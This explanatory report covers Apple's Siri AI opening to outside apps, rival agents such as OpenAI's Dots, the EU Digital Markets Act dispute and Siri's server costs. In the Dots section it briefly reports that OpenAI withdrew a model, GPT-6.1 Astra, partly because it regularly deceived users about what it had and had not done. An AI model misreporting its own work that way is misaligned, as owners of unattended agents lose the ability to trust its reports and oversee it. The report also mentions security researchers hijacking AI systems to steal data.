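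Siri has fewer choices to make with custom actions, because something must first connect the app with the request. When a search makes that connection, the developer with the better index has an advantage. For example, someone might keep reading lists in two apps and ask Siri for the last book they added. If only one app has made its list searchable, Siri can return only a book from that list, even if the person added a newer one to the other app.

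Developers who compete for the same requests will be tempted to describe their actions as broadly as possible. A taxi company could describe its booking action as suitable for "any journey", including those the customer would rather make by train. Web publishers have tried to influence search engines in much the same way for decades, but a search engine shows several results, so the reader can skip a bad one. Siri may run a single action, and the customer may not realise there was an alternative.

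Apple also competes for some of these requests. A person who says "make a note of this" may have Apple's Notes and two other note apps. If Siri also chooses among these based on past use, Notes starts with an advantage because it comes with the phone. Apple could reduce that advantage by letting people choose a default app for each type of request. This would also help the developer of a new app, who could ask customers to change one setting instead of waiting for Siri's choice to change as they use the app.

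### Purchases, commission and the missing terms

According to Apple's announcement, Siri AI can place an order through a custom action. Under long-standing App Store rules, Apple takes no commission on physical goods bought in an app, such as sneakers, but normally takes 15 or 30 percent of digital purchases and subscriptions. If Apple applies the same rules to purchases through Siri, the shoe shop would owe nothing on its $10 profit, while the water tracker would pay $3 or $6 of each $20 subscription.

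Apple has a stronger argument for taking a share of some sales made through Siri than of sales made inside an app, because Siri would have handled the conversation and possibly chosen the shop. Developers could reply that the customer already had their app and that Siri saved the customer a few taps. That reply is more convincing when the customer names the shop, and Siri just makes the purchase more convenient, than when the customer asks for "some running shoes" and Siri brings in the sale by picking the shop.

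Charging developers to have Siri choose their apps would change their relationship with Apple more than a commission would. Apple already sells ads in App Store search results, so developers will want to know whether they can also pay for a better position in Siri. If they can, a company with a large budget could buy requests that would otherwise have gone to the app a customer usually uses.

Mistakes also cost the shop money. Suppose Siri orders the wrong size in one order out of 100, and each return costs the shop $8. On average, this adds only 8 cents per order to the 50 cents in lost browsing, but the shop pays it even when Siri misunderstood the customer. The shop can reduce the risk by asking the customer to confirm the shoe, the size and the price, but an order that needs three answers is hardly quicker than opening the app.

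Radar Digital reports daily limits and future charges, which add to the uncertainty left by Apple's unpublished policies. A shop's regular customer could use up the day's allowance on other apps before trying to place an order.

The uncertainty matters less to a developer such as Morgan, who can add Siri support to existing actions with little code and remove it if the terms are bad. A large retailer would have to redesign how it sells, train its customer service staff and agree on who pays for mistaken orders, so it has more reason to wait for the terms or to start with order tracking, which would be useful under almost any terms.

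### What happened with SiriKit and Alexa skills

Developers have heard before that voice would become an important way to reach customers. In 2016, SiriKit supported so few types of request that most of them had nothing to build. Those whose apps did fit now have to redo the work for App Intents. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reports that Apple formally deprecated SiriKit in June 2026, telling developers to stop relying on it and giving them two to three years to switch.

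App Intents accepted any kind of action from the start, but some developers were slow to use it. According to TWiT's summary, Cassinelli thinks this was because Apple's documentation was unclear or complicated and did not give developers convincing uses. Most apps also gained little from it, because people generally had to say a fixed phrase containing the app's name or build an automation in Shortcuts. Few customers did either, so few asked developers to support more actions.

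Amazon took almost the opposite approach with Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speakers. In 2015, it let outside developers build voice apps for Alexa, called skills, on almost any subject. By 2019, Amazon counted more than 100,000 of them, but many seem to have been little used. VoiceLabs, a company that analysed voice apps, reported in January 2017 that 69 percent of Alexa skills had one customer review or none. It also found that someone who tried a voice app on Alexa or Google's assistant had only a 3 percent chance of still using it in the second week.

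At that rate, a developer who persuaded 1,000 people to try a skill would have about 30 left a week later. People had to discover a skill, remember its name and phrase the request in a way it could process. Without a screen, a speaker could not display the available skills. Developers also had few ways to earn money from the people who stayed. Amazon began paying the makers of some popular skills in 2017 but ended the payments in 2024.

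Siri AI avoids several of these problems. The parcel app's customer has already installed it, signed in and placed an order, whereas many Alexa skills had to attract new customers by voice alone. The customer can use ordinary words, and can finish the task on the screen if Siri can't. Developers often had to build a skill as a separate product, write its dialogue and run a server for it. An app intent reuses code that the app needs anyway and works in Shortcuts, so the work is useful even if few people talk to Siri.

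The effort may also be worthwhile because a developer who has worked out which actions make sense for one assistant can reuse much of that thinking for the next. Crosley's other app, a shopping list called Get Bananas, already lets Anthropic's Claude read and change the list through MCP, and Crosley expects that a few app intents could let Siri do the same with the same stored data.

Customers still have to remember what an assistant can do. A customer with 60 apps cannot know which of them work with Siri, or which actions, up to 40 per app, they offer. If the first two requests fail, that customer may not try a third, even after the developer has fixed the fault. Alexa's history suggests that the number of apps that add support in spring 2027 will be a poor measure of success. The number of customers who repeat a request in the second week will be a better measure, and a developer can track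 it by counting how often Siri runs each action.

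## How rival assistants act in apps, and the European dispute over equal access

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all act in other companies' apps or services, but not always in the way Siri does. Siri AI calls actions that an app has declared on the device. An assistant can also connect to the company's online service without using the app, or operate the screen as a person would, by looking, clicking and typing.

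| | Declared actions on the device | Connection to an online service | Operating the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Siri AI, Gemini on Android | Plugins and connectors in ChatGPT | Codex and Claude Cowork on a computer |
| Inputs | The request, the phone's index, the screen, the app's content | The request and the data the company's server holds for that account | Pictures of the screen, sometimes with a text description |
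| Coverage | Installed apps with declared actions | Services with a connector, from any device | Almost any app or website a person can use |
| Speed | Usually one call per action | Usually one call per action | Often dozens of steps per task |
| Typical failures | No suitable action, wrong order or contact | No connector, expired sign-in, data that exists only on the phone | Wrong button, changed layout, login page |
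| Whose consent | The system's maker, the app's developer, the owner | The online company, the account holder | The system's maker, the owner |

AppFunctions is Google's Android counterpart to Apple's App Intents. A developer declares a function, such as creating a note, and Gemini can then call it on the phone. Through AppFunctions, Gemini can call only the functions developers have declared, and Siri has the same limit with App Intents. Apple and Google each control which assistants may call these actions on their systems.

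An online connection avoids that control. The parcel company's app already uses a server. If the company builds a connector from that server to ChatGPT, a customer can sign in once and then ask about the kettle from a laptop, even with the phone switched off. But ChatGPT can get only what the server holds, so it can't reach a diary app that stores everything on the phone. The company also has to be willing to build the connector, and a shop that earns money from browsing has the same reasons to hesitate as it has with Siri.

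An assistant that operates the screen needs no help from an app's developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* reports that Codex can use any app on a Mac by looking at the screen, moving its own cursor and typing, and that several agents can work at once. Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* reports that people can tell Codex which app to use or let the model choose, and that Anthropic's Claude Cowork can also operate a computer.

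Operating an app through its screen is slow. Models in the *iOSWorld* tests averaged between 21 and 45 steps per task. If each step takes three seconds, 40 steps take two minutes, while one call to a declared action may take a few seconds. Two minutes is too long for someone standing in a kitchen but hardly matters to someone who has left an agent to work overnight. Mistakes matter in both cases. A model may press "Cancel order" instead of "Change order", or fail to find a button that the developer has moved.

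Many products combine these methods. In 2025, The Decoder described a ChatGPT agent that could choose between a visual browser, a text browser, direct access to programming interfaces and connectors for services such as Gmail. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, uses plugins for connected services and can also operate the owner's computer in the background, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). If the parcel company has no plugin, such an agent can try the company's website. Siri cannot fall back on the website when a developer has not declared the action.

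### What OpenAI's Dots can do

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A Dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working after its owner closes the app. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, a Dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. The owner can reach it by text message, voice call, Slack or Teams. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that the cloud computer has a browser and that a Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions.

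A new Dot can use only its own Linux machine. It asks for access to other tools when a task needs them. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found that these requests "felt natural" and were not annoying. The owner can also let the Dot use a Mac, as long as the ChatGPT app is open on it.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test in which Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, tried a Dot on office work. The Dot declined an invitation to a radio show that clashed with Newton's schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help fill in a form for an insurance broker, it found the lease, looked things up on city websites and checked budget documents. The insurance form shows the advantage of a cloud agent, because no single app could have declared an action for it.

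To move the kettle delivery to Friday and tell Sam, a Dot would look for a plugin from the parcel company. If it found none, it could change the day on the company's website, using its cloud browser. Telling Sam may be harder, because a Dot in a data centre cannot open Chatter if Chatter exists only as a phone app. Siri can run the action that Chatter has declared for sending a message, but it cannot change the delivery day if the parcel company has declared no action for that.

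Dots also make mistakes that Siri users are less likely to meet. Voorhees (2026), *ChatGPT Dots Gain Widget and New Shortcuts Actions*, an October review, found that scheduled tasks failed too often and for unclear reasons. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. That fault is particularly dangerous in an agent that works unattended, because its report may be all the owner sees. OpenAI's executives assured users that the older model in Dots was much better aligned, meaning it behaves more as its makers and users intend.

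At launch, only people on ChatGPT's more expensive plans could use Dots. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password. US customers on the Plus plan can also buy things through a feature called Wallet, which requires their approval for each purchase. A new view shows what a Dot is doing in the background, so its owner can stop or redirect it.

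### What outside assistants may do on an iPhone

Apple keeps iPhone apps separate from one another, so the ChatGPT app cannot read another app's screen or tap its buttons, as Codex can on a Mac. With the owner's permission, ChatGPT can use the interfaces Apple offers to every app, such as those for contacts, calendars and photos. It can also open another app through a link, or prepare a text message for the owner to send.

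OpenAI can declare app intents for ChatGPT, as any developer can for their app. This lets Siri and Shortcuts use ChatGPT, but it does not let ChatGPT use other apps. When the parcel app's developer marks "track delivery" as a tool, Siri AI is the only assistant that can use it.

Dots show how little this lets an outside assistant do on the phone. In October, OpenAI added a widget and three Shortcuts actions that let the owner message, dictate to or call a Dot. The owner can assign one of these actions to the iPhone's Action button and reach the Dot with one press. But Voorhees found that the actions only open the conversation with the Dot. They can't take input from other apps or return anything those apps could use, so a shortcut can't get Friday's delivery time from the Dot and put it in a note.

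OpenAI could improve its side of this by writing actions that return a result, but the owner would still have to build the automation by hand, because the Dot could not look through the phone's apps and choose an action itself. A Dot can change a delivery on a website but not through the parcel app on its owner's phone.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Apple planned to let more chatbots answer questions inside Siri. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), users would choose among installed chatbots such as Claude and Gemini in a setting called Extensions. OpenAI would lose its exclusive place in Siri, and Apple could earn more from subscriptions sold through the App Store.

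Apple did not announce this in June. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, called it an important feature still missing from iOS 27. The version Apple released in September has an Extensions setting, but the extension it offers is ChatGPT.

People can use ChatGPT through Siri with or without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* explains that people with Siri AI must ask for ChatGPT explicitly before Siri sends it a prompt, photo or file, and that they cannot turn off the confirmation. People with the older Siri can turn off the confirmation for ordinary requests. ChatGPT is therefore slightly harder to reach through the new Siri than the old one.

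Someone who prefers typing can switch between Siri and ChatGPT in the Siri app. In the June beta, users could hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose an assistant, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026). 9to5Mac reported that neither assistant could read the other's part of the conversation and that the app returned to Siri when reopened. There appeared to be no way to make ChatGPT the default.

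The extension does not let ChatGPT call other apps' intents. Siri sends ChatGPT a question, perhaps with a photo or document, and ChatGPT returns text or an image. If the customer asks ChatGPT through Siri when the kettle will arrive, ChatGPT cannot use "track delivery" to find out. In the June beta, Siri also could not read ChatGPT's answer, which would have caused a problem if the customer then told Siri to "send that to Sam".

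In September, a code analyst who uses the name pdfu found unreleased private interfaces in iOS 27 and the Mac's new system. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes one of them, Model Delegation, which would let Claude appear in Siri the way ChatGPT does. Claude would then presumably have the same limits as ChatGPT.

Another mechanism could matter far more because, according to *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), it can replace the server model that Siri AI itself uses. A replacement model would probably work inside Apple's agentic planner and choose among the same app intents as Apple's own model. Neither interface was open to the public in mid-September. The code shows that Apple has prepared for outside models, but it doesn't show which ones Apple will admit or when.

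### Does Siri's reach threaten ChatGPT?

Siri can take requests away from ChatGPT without having the best model, as long as it is intelligent enough for routine tasks across the whole phone. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, argued in July that Siri's new chatbot abilities seriously threaten OpenAI because most ChatGPT users use it for free. Claude and ChatGPT are very capable inside their own apps, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controls an operating system.

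Viticci made this argument even though Siri's models felt two years old to him next to those of the leading companies. He also wrote that the first version of Siri AI was not an agent and was unsuitable for long tasks or deep research. In his view, Apple usually starts with a simple product for everyone and extends it until it also suits demanding users. The opening in November fits that pattern, since the lack of outside apps was one of his main complaints in July.

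Amanda Caswell (2026) had argued nearly the opposite in *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri*, the day after Apple announced Siri AI. She suggested that Apple had finally fixed Siri, but that ChatGPT and autonomous agents had meanwhile changed what people want. Someone who expects an assistant to complete an insurance form may not be impressed by one that can send a message.

Events since June support Caswell in one respect, because large companies now sell or promote such agents to ordinary people. OpenAI has Dots, and Meta offers Muse, a free agent it plans to fund by taking a cut of transactions. A free agent weakens Viticci's argument, because people who won't pay for ChatGPT could still get something more autonomous than Siri. Apple is reportedly planning a version of Siri closer to Dots, which suggests it takes the competition seriously.

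But demand for agents may have grown more slowly than Caswell suggested. Ortiz, a technology reporter, was among their biggest sceptics and had rarely found a helpful use for one before trying a Dot this autumn. If a specialist took that long to persuade, many iPhone owners probably still want Siri to do simple things properly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in September to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday". Dots still require a paid plan.

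Viticci's argument is stronger for short requests on the phone, while Caswell's is stronger for work that lasts hours or draws on many websites. The same person could ask Siri to send a text and a Dot to sort out their insurance. Dividing tasks this way would still hurt OpenAI, because people who ask it fewer everyday questions have fewer chances to discover what its paid agents can do. Apple would benefit most among people who never needed an agent.

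Siri's advantage also depends partly on Apple's rules. If ChatGPT could call the same app intents, it would combine a stronger model with much of Siri's ability to act in apps. Apple and the EU are disputing whether Apple has to allow that.

### Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that regulates the largest digital platforms, whose owners it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission, which enforces it, has designated Apple as a gatekeeper for the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS. Under Article 6(7), the gatekeeper of an operating system must give other companies access, free of charge, to the hardware and software features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

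The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that Apple must give third parties access to features equivalent to Siri AI's, subject to user consent. If Siri can find an order in the parcel app and change its delivery day, it seems a customer could choose to let ChatGPT do so too.

| Device | Siri AI in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | No | The DMA's duty covers iOS |
| iPad | No | The duty covers iPadOS |
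| Apple Watch | No | Siri AI on the watch needs an iPhone that has it |
| Mac | Yes | The Commission has not designated macOS |
| Vision Pro | Yes | The Commission has not designated visionOS |

The reasons in the last two rows are inferences from the Commission's list of designated services, and they fit what Apple did. European privacy law is not the obstacle, since Siri AI reads people's messages and files on a Mac too.

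### Apple's argument

On the day it announced the assistant, Apple blamed the DMA for delaying it in the EU. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators would make it give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a device, allowing the system to read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple also points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

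Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that the proposal would have limited the data these assistants could access. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. By Apple's account, the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal.

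The security concern is justified, because every additional assistant that can act in apps gives attackers another target, and not every company will test its assistant as carefully as Apple or OpenAI. Data sent to another company's servers also loses the guarantees of Private Cloud Compute. The owner's consent doesn't protect people such as Sam, whose messages the other company would receive.

Apple's safeguards weaken the case for keeping rivals out completely, though. The software that asks the owner to confirm Siri's risky actions could also stop a risky request from ChatGPT. Apple evidently believes some form of controlled access is possible, because it intended the Trusted System Agent to provide it.

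Withholding app intents also does not keep private data away from outside agents. OpenAI has been rolling out Dots to Plus and Pro customers in the EU since 2 December, after regulatory approvals delayed them. An iPhone owner in Paris can let a Dot sign in to websites and connect it to an email account, but cannot use Siri AI. Once signed in, the Dot can potentially use anything the account allows.

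### The Commission's answer

The Commission rejects Apple's account of who is to blame. In June, its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the choice to withhold Siri AI "Apple's and Apple's only", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. He said nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products.

This describes the law correctly but leaves out the burden of complying. Apple may release Siri AI on iPhones whenever it likes if rivals get equivalent access. If it released the assistant without that access, the Commission could fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20 percent for repeated infringements. Ten percent of Apple's turnover is tens of billions of dollars.

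The two sides also disagree about whether Apple offered a solution. A Commission spokesperson told Neowin that Apple "did not develop proposals" for access that would comply with the DMA (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026). According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Regnier said that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which was "not an option".

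Apple's gradual introduction and the European Commission's exemption probably cover the same 18 months. Had Apple launched Siri AI in the EU in September 2026 on those terms, rivals might have waited until March 2028 for full access. The Commission considers such a delay illegal and argues that it might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market. The market's pace supports this concern. OpenAI brought Dots to the EU about two months after their launch, and people who spend 18 months building habits around Siri may not look for an alternative afterwards.

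It is harder to judge whether the Commission was also asking for something unsafe. In its published answer, the Commission asks for equivalent access with the user's consent and a "safe and compliant solution", which is much narrower than the unlimited access Apple describes, but officials may have asked for more in meetings. The detailed proposals would show whether Apple's intermediary gave rivals all of Siri's abilities or only some, and whether 18 months was technically necessary.

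Apple has a wider interest in the dispute. The previous September, Apple (2025) recommended that the EU repeal the DMA or, failing that, move its enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency. A popular feature that Europeans cannot use helps Apple argue for those changes. Its security argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence for it.

One compromise would be to let outside models work inside Siri's planner. ChatGPT, for example, could choose the actions while Apple's software ran them and asked the user to confirm them. Apple's private interface for replacing Siri's server model suggests that it has already done part of the engineering, though Apple has not said that it built the interface for this purpose. OpenAI might object that its model would still be working inside Apple's product.

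### The parallel case against Google

The Commission is dealing with the same question on Android, where Gemini is already available. In January 2026, it began proceedings to specify what access Google must give to other AI services. In April, it proposed measures that would let rival assistants work with the apps on a person's phone. Its examples were sending an email through their preferred email app, ordering food and sharing a photo with friends.

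These examples resemble what Siri AI does, so the Android case is the best available guide to what the Commission would want on the iPhone. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) expected a final decision by 27 July that would legally bind Google's parent company, Alphabet, to the measures.

The Commission could use the same procedure for Siri AI, as it did for iOS when it specified how Apple must let other companies' smartwatches and headphones work with iPhones. The procedure takes six months and carries no fine, because it specifies what a company must do without ruling on whether it has broken the law. But it would not force Apple to release Siri AI. Google has to open features that Europeans already use, while Apple can avoid having to give rivals access to Siri AI's features by continuing to withhold those features from Europeans.

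### The position in December 2026

The dispute has moved little since June. In *Siri AI en Europe*, Lefebvre (2026) noted in August that the Commission had promised in its published answer to continue discussions with Apple. Apple had said in June that it would also keep talking but had no timeline. By early December, neither had announced an agreement. The November preview did not bring Siri AI to iPhones in the EU, although it was open to "any developer" according to the announcement that Tsai quotes.

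Apple said in June that developers located in the EU cannot test or use the new Siri AI features on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS. The statement does not exclude macOS or visionOS, and the preview runs on both. A developer in Berlin should therefore be able to connect a Mac version of the parcel app to Siri AI and test whether "where's my parcel?" leads to the right action.

The same developer can write the iPhone app's intents and test much of them using Apple's testing framework, Shortcuts and Spotlight, without Siri AI. These tests cover the app's own code, which the Mac and iPhone versions can largely share.

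They don't show how Siri AI behaves on the phone itself, so the developer cannot check whether it understands "this one" when a customer has an order open on the screen, or whether it connects a vague question with the right app among the 60 on their iPhone. A company with staff in London could ask a colleague there to test this, since the UK is outside the EU and Apple's preview allows internal testers. A developer who works alone in Berlin and sells the app worldwide may first learn about such faults from customers abroad.

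## The 2.5 billion daily requests and the cost of answering them

People make more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day, according to Apple. *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Lilian Rincon, an Apple vice president responsible for AI products, gave the figure at the iPhone event on 9 September 2026. John Ternus, who had succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September, repeated it on 2 November, when Apple discussed its quarterly results with analysts.

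Neither statement shows how much people use the new assistant. Rincon spoke five days before Apple released iOS 27, so almost all the requests came from people using the old Siri. Ternus could have given a newer figure but repeated "more than 2.5 billion". Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that this number covers Siri as a whole, and that Apple did not say how many people use Siri AI or how many devices run it.

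Malik (2024) quotes Craig Federighi saying in an October 2024 interview that Siri handled "something like 1.5 billion requests every day". Malik remembered Apple giving roughly the same number at WWDC that June. If Apple counted the same way each time, daily requests grew by two thirds to 2.5 billion in just under two years, or about 30 percent a year. Siri AI can't explain that growth, because the public did not have it yet.

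Apple also has more than 2.5 billion active devices, according to a count that MacRumors (2026) reported in January and Apple's executives repeated in November, so Siri gets about one request per device per day. In 2024, Malik compared the 1.5 billion daily requests with 2.2 billion devices, which gives about 0.7. People therefore seem to use Siri more on each device than in 2024, although all these numbers are rounded and the older device count is an estimate.

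Use could vary widely between owners. If the typical owner has two Apple devices and only one owner in five talks to Siri on a given day, those who do would average ten requests each. Malik owned most kinds of Apple device and rarely used Siri on any of them.

### What counts as a request

Apple has not said what it counts as a request. Setting a timer presumably counts, and so does sending a pair of sneakers to a partner, though the second is far harder. Someone who asks a question three times because Siri misheard it has probably added three requests to the total and received one answer. Apple has also not published how many requests succeed or how many run an action in an outside app.

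A better assistant could lower the number of daily requests. A basketball coach who wants to add Maya to the Tigers and then open the team's page needs one request if Siri AI can combine the two actions, and at least two if it can't. Conversations may raise the number, since each follow-up question could count as a new request.

The same problem affects comparisons with rivals. Rincon called Siri "one of the most widely used assistants in the world", and Schwartz assumed that Google was ahead of it, but neither gave a figure for any rival. Even with such a figure, comparing the number of requests could be misleading, because some requests involve much more work than others. Someone cooking dinner may ask Siri for a dozen timers and conversions, which would count for twelve times as much as a single message that leaves a Dot working on an insurance form for an hour.

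### How Apple accounts for the cost

The 2.5 billion daily requests average about 29,000 per second, and Apple needs enough capacity for the busiest hours. A request handled on the phone costs Apple almost nothing extra, while one sent to Private Cloud Compute uses a server that Apple owns or rents. In the preview, custom actions always go to Private Cloud Compute, so opening Siri to every app adds more of these expensive requests.

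On the November call, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, explained where these costs will appear, in remarks quoted in *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026). Apple will count the cloud costs of Siri AI as a cost of its Services division, which includes iCloud and the App Store. It will also treat part of a device's price as payment for Siri AI, as it already does for Maps and iCloud, and record that part as revenue gradually over the device's life.

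For example, if Apple assigned $30 of a $1,000 phone's price to Siri AI and spread it over three years, it would record $10 of that revenue each year instead of $30 at once. The customer would pay the same price and Apple would have the money from the start, but its reported revenue and profit would be slightly lower in the quarter of the sale. Parekh said both changes would affect gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services.

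Rijo's headline figure of $20.8 billion is a different cost, the upper end of Apple's forecast for operating expenses in the December quarter. The forecast range starts at $20.4 billion and represents an increase of 11 to 13 percent from a year earlier. Apple's operating expenses in the September quarter were about $19.2 billion, calculated from the revenue and gross margin that Apple (2026) reported and the operating income of $35.6 billion in Who Reports Today's *How Does Apple (AAPL) Make Money?* (2026).

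Operating expenses include research, marketing and administration across the whole company. Parekh attributed the expected rise to research and development, "in particular AI". Apple counts the servers that answer people's requests under the cost of Services, so the $20.8 billion is not the cost of running Siri.

Apple's spending on AI is also spread across several parts of its accounts. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an advisory firm's analysis of the annual report, describes this spending as mostly rent and licences. In the financial year that ended in September, Apple's research and development spending rose by 32 percent to $45.8 billion, partly because of AI infrastructure. Its capital spending, which includes buildings and equipment, fell from $12.7 billion to $9.0 billion. By comparison, Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, spent $28.5 billion on data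 centres and equipment in three months.

Over the same year, Apple's commitments to buy goods and services rose from $13.3 billion to $24.8 billion, and the licensed rights on its balance sheet rose from $16.1 billion to $29.6 billion. Apple names no supplier, and the commitments include rights to films and other content, so it is unclear how much of either increase comes from the agreement with Google. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the licences added during the year will cost about $3 billion a year, roughly three times the reported price of Apple's Gemini licence. Either those licences cover more than Gemini or the reported price is too low.

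Renting suits a company that doesn't know how much people will use its assistant, because it can avoid paying for data centres it may not fully use. But computing capacity may be scarce or expensive when Apple needs more. Apple warns investors about this risk in its annual report and acknowledges there that it depends on outside cloud providers.

### What the servers might cost

Apple has not said what a server request costs or what share of the 2.5 billion daily requests reaches its servers. The table shows the yearly bill under different assumptions about both.

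| Share of requests that reach servers | At $0.001 each | At $0.01 each | At $0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $46 million | $460 million | $2.3 billion |
| 20% | $180 million | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 50% | $460 million | $4.6 billion | $23 billion |

If a fifth of requests reach the servers, the bill is about $180 million a year at a tenth of a cent each and $1.8 billion at one cent. Apple could afford either. Services brought in $31.6 billion in the September quarter alone (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*). Rijo puts the gross margin of Services at 76 percent, so providing them cost Apple about $7.6 billion that quarter. The larger bill, about $450 million a quarter, would add about 6 percent to that cost and take about 1.4 percentage points off the margin. The smaller bill would have about a tenth of that effect.

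The right-hand column matters more as Siri takes on longer tasks. Because the planner chooses one action at a time, a request with four steps may need the model to run four times or more. If only 5 percent of requests reached the servers but each cost five cents, Apple would pay more than if 20 percent did at one cent each. The cost of answering requests could rise several times even if their number stayed at 2.5 billion a day.

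Apple may recover the money without charging for Siri. When analysts asked about selling more AI features, Ternus said the assistant offered "a compelling reason for upgrading or switching" (Wheatley, 2026, *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings*). Apple sold $254 billion of iPhones in the financial year and kept 39.3 percent of its product revenue as gross margin. At that margin, a rise of about 1.8 percent in iPhone sales would pay a $1.8 billion server bill.

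It will be hard to tell whether this happens, because iPhone sales can rise quickly for other reasons. They grew by 21 percent in the last financial year, which ended twelve days after Siri AI's release.

### Daily limits and paid capacity

Apple was already planning to limit use of Siri AI when it announced the assistant in June. Saleem's *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google’s Gemini* reported daily limits, with more use for subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan. In August, IT之家's *库克称苹果正评估算力成本，Siri AI额度方案尚未完善* (2026), a Chinese summary of a 9to5Mac article, reported that Apple was still assessing the computing costs and how to charge for them.

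On the November call, Ternus confirmed limits on features that use server models, including Siri AI and photo editing, and said that anyone who needed more "will be able to purchase expanded access in the future". Quintet (2026), in *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use*, notes that Apple gave no price or date for this access and no size for the free allowance. Apple also did not say whether the extra access would be part of every iCloud+ plan, a new plan or a separate top-up. Snell reports that Apple already considers iCloud+ membership when setting a person's daily allowance.

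A daily limit protects Apple mainly from the cost of its heaviest users. At an assumed one cent per request, someone who makes two server requests a day costs Apple about $7 a year, and someone who makes 100 costs $365. A limit of 20 a day would reduce the heavier user's cost to at most $73 a year.

Quintet expects that after someone reaches the limit, simple requests handled on the phone could continue. Custom actions could not, unless Apple exempts them, because they need Private Cloud Compute. Apple has not said whether Siri and photo editing share one allowance. If they do, someone who edits holiday photos at lunchtime might find in the evening that Siri can no longer track a parcel, and might conclude that the parcel company's connection to Siri is unreliable even though the company did nothing wrong.

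Paid access could cover a good part of the cost if enough people wanted it. To raise $1.8 billion a year, Apple would need about 150 million people to pay an extra $1 a month, or 30 million to pay $5. It would need somewhat more than that, because people who buy extra capacity will use more of it. A low free limit would sell more subscriptions, but it would also discourage people from trying Siri with outside apps just when developers need them to experiment.

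### How investors reacted

Apple's results for the September quarter beat analysts' expectations, but its shares fell that evening. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the shares were flat after Apple published the results and fell after it gave its forecasts on the earnings call, which suggests that investors were reacting to the forecasts.

Two forecasts disappointed investors. Apple expected its gross margin to fall from 47.9 percent to between 45 and 46 percent in the December quarter. It also expected Services revenue to grow 8 to 9 percent, below the 10.7 percent analysts had hoped for, according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*.

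Siri AI probably explains only a small part of the lower margin. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Apple blamed memory chip prices and the cost of expanding Siri AI. Cape Fear Advisors attributes most of the decline to memory. Tariff refunds that Apple does not expect to receive again added about one percentage point to the September margin. A server bill of $1.8 billion a year, or about $460 million a quarter, would equal only 0.4 percent of the September quarter's revenue.

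However, investors had doubts about Siri. When analysts asked about Apple's plans for it and about the shift towards autonomous agents, Ternus answered in general terms. Gene Munster, who invests in Apple, wrote afterwards that the company clearly did not want to discuss personalised agents and called them the biggest risk to its ecosystem. Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America, thought Siri AI was much more capable than before but asked, "how do you take it to the next level?" Apple had been similarly vague in January, when Fortune (2026) described its replies to questions about its Google partnership and the return on its AI spending as "canned nonanswers".

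Other observers see Apple's restraint as an advantage. Jacob Bourne of the research firm EMARKETER said in a Guardian article, which Tsai also quotes, that Apple's "tepid approach" to AI infrastructure had helped preserve its cash flow. Apple had about $136 billion left in the financial year after paying for operations and capital spending. Even the $9.1 billion bill in the table would take only 7 percent of that.

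The fall in the share price says nothing about the opening to all apps, because Apple announced the Developer Preview the next day.

### Whether Siri's existing users will use it with apps

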